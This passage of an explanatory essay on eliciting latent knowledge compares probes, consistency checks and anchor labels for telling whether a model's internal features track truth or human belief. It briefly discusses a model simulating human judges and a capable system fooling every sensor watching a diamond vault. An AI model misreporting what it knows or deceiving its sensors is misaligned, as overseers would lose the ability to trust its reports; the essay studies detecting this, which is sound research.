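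The good results depended on which layer was probed. Probes on middle layers mostly matched the truth, while those on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. The rule for choosing a layer used only performance on the easy questions, so it didn't require labels for the hard ones. However, the models had learned from correct labels how to answer as Alice. This may have made the truth easier to find in their activations than it would be for questions that have no correct labels.

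### Hard questions that people can still grade

Every experiment described so far needed correct answers to its hard questions. Mallen and colleagues explain that they couldn't work in fields where human experts struggle, because they would have had nothing to measure progress against. Hase and colleagues acknowledge the same limit and say their results may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems.

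An experiment with gradable questions can show that a sign carries over from third-grade science to college physics. It usually can't show that a method tracks truth rather than expert opinion, because the answer key records what experts believe. A model that perfectly simulated a physics professor would get full marks on an exam that a professor had marked. Mallen and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the models a false set of answers to follow, but the experimenters wrote the rules behind Bob's mistakes. A misconception that runs through most of a model's training text may be harder to separate from the truth.

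Hase and colleagues also couldn't verify that their test questions were absent from the models' training data. A model may answer a college question correctly because it has read the answer, which can't happen with a question that nobody has answered.

Failures on questions people can grade are more informative than successes. Most of the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested partly followed a professor's opinion instead of the mathematics, even when people knew the right answer. There is little reason to trust such a method when people don't know the answer. A method that succeeds may still fail on questions nobody can grade, and Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed until they cause serious harm.

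A partial remedy is to withhold known answers from the model. Someone could train a model only on text from before a certain date, orient a probe using facts that people knew then, and test it on questions that people settled later. The experts of the time would have been wrong or unsure about some of these questions, so a probe that tracks truth would score differently from one that tracks expert opinion. A reader of Burns's post suggested applying CCS with current models to open scientific questions that researchers expect to resolve soon, then waiting for the answers.

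### Christiano and Burns on what labels are for

In their 2022 exchange, Burns thought that his results refuted the intuition that a model can't be made honest without supervision, while Christiano considered this an overstatement. In Christiano's view, unsupervised methods mostly work if a model represents truth in a sufficiently simple way, and supervised methods that favour simple solutions need nearly the same assumption. If a single direction in the activations represents truth, reading it off is much simpler than calculating what would convince a human judge, so either kind of method should find it.

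Favoring simplicity could help separate honest answers from predictions of what people would say, which easy labels can't do. Christiano thought it more likely than not that honest answers would remain simpler for some time after models surpass people, and Burns was somewhat more confident. The argument is weaker for a language model that already represents what people would say, because a probe could read that feature just as easily.

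Christiano also thought that adding any available labels can only make a method more likely to work. But he said that if a method *needs* the labels to perform well, one should probably assume it is overfitting. He saw labels as mostly useful for validating results found without them, and Burns basically agreed.

The first claim holds for correct labels, but not for labels that repeat common misconceptions. The warning about overfitting matters more when the labels are used to fit more parameters. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can normally fit a hundred labels perfectly even if they are random, so a perfect fit would be uninformative. Using the labels only to choose between a labeling and its reverse carries almost no risk of overfitting, and CCS always requires outside information for that choice.

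Christiano wasn't sure whether to train on consistency and validate with labels, or to train on labels and validate with consistency. Burns doubted the second option because he didn't think it would add much information to find that a supervised probe is consistent in ways that people can check.

Mallen and colleagues' results favor using labels for training, at least when the labels are reliable, since their best supervised probe closed 75 percent of the gap and CCS closed 54 percent. But labels used for training can't also give an unbiased measure of accuracy. Either way, the labels come from easy questions, which the direct translator and the human simulator both answer correctly.

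Consistency checks can at least be used on hard questions, because people can see that a probe has labeled both a claim and its negation true without knowing the answer. They seem more useful for this than Burns acknowledged. A probe that fails these checks on hard questions isn't tracking truth there. Passing is weaker evidence, because human beliefs are fairly consistent too, so a probe that tracks them could also pass.

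Another reader of the post suggested stricter checks, such as requiring a probe that accepts "A" and "if A then B" to also accept "B". A superhuman model's beliefs should pass more of these checks than human beliefs do, so the checks might show which of two features represents the model's beliefs and which represents people's. This would work only if the model represents people's beliefs with their inconsistencies included.

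### Proofs, programs and outcomes

Some anchor labels can come from programs that check answers, so they don't depend on a person's opinion. Wen and colleagues describe rewards based on such checks as a standard way to go beyond human supervision.

A proof checker is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the program could certify an AI system's proof even if no person could have found it. But people have to translate the question into the formal language, and if they translate it wrongly, the checker certifies the answer to a different question.

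**Executed code.** Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that no fifth power is the sum of only four other fifth powers. A computer search in 1966 found that

$$27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5.$$

Experts might have labeled the conjecture "true" in 1965, but a few lines of code can show that it is false. A computer can also work out the answers in the arithmetic datasets of Mallen and colleagues, however large the numbers. But running a program on a thousand inputs shows only that it works on those inputs, and people normally choose the inputs and decide which outputs are right.

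Later outcomes can show whether a forecast was right, and better instruments can reveal facts that were hidden. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune. Astronomers had calculated its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but nobody had knowingly observed it until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846. His observation corrected the calculated position by one degree.

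Outcomes can be weak evidence, though. Suppose people give each of a series of independent events a 60 percent chance, a feature inside a model gives each an 80 percent chance, and 80 percent is correct. Each result multiplies the odds in favor of the feature by 4/3 if the event happens and by 1/2 if it doesn't. On average, it takes about 32 results for the evidence to reach 19 to 1. A single surprising outcome is decisive only if one of the forecasts was nearly certain.

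| Source of the label | Questions it reaches | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Mathematical claims with a known proof or disproof, and some properties of programs | Whether the formal statement matches the question |
| Executed code | Finite calculations and behavior on particular inputs | Which inputs to try and what counts as correct |
| Later outcome | Forecasts, and hidden facts that someone later observes | What counts as the event and which instruments to trust |
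| None of these | What would have happened otherwise, moral questions, and events that left no trace | Nearly everything |

Friedl and colleagues doubt that all facts of interest will ever be directly observable. For the questions in the last row, anchors have to come from other subjects. A mathematical claim that experts got wrong can show that, in mathematics, a probe follows the truth instead of expert opinion. Whether the same probe does so in medicine depends on how well it generalizes.

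Instruments can also mislead. If the anchor for night 9 is a reading from the vault's camera, it will show the diamond in place. Camera readings can rule out a labeling based on what people expect to see, but they can't distinguish a labeling based on the truth from one based on what the camera will record. Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, since a capable enough system might fool them all.

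### Number, source and wording

A method can depend on human judgement through the number of labels it needs, where people can get them, or how the task is worded. These kinds of dependence are easy to confuse because a method can reduce one without reducing the others.

The number of anchor labels doesn't determine how much a labeling depends on human judgement. Ten thousand labels from thermometers involve hardly any human opinion about the answers, while a single crowd worker's label on a common misconception can make the whole labeling follow human belief. Using fewer labels saves money and lets people check each one more carefully, but it doesn't provide labels for questions that nobody can answer.

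ICM still depends on how people word the task, even though Wen and colleagues describe their aim as ignoring weak human supervision altogether, and wording can matter as much as labels. In one experiment by Mallen and colleagues with the language model Mistral-7B, the questions came in various styles, and a PCA probe trained on all of them closed none of the gap between Bob's answers and the truth. When every question ended with "Is the statement factually correct?", the same kind of probe closed 67 percent of the gap.

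To write such a sentence, people must know what they want to find out, which is usually much easier than knowing the answer. They can still ask the wrong question. On night 9, for example, an honest reporter asked "Does the camera show a diamond?" will answer "Yes".
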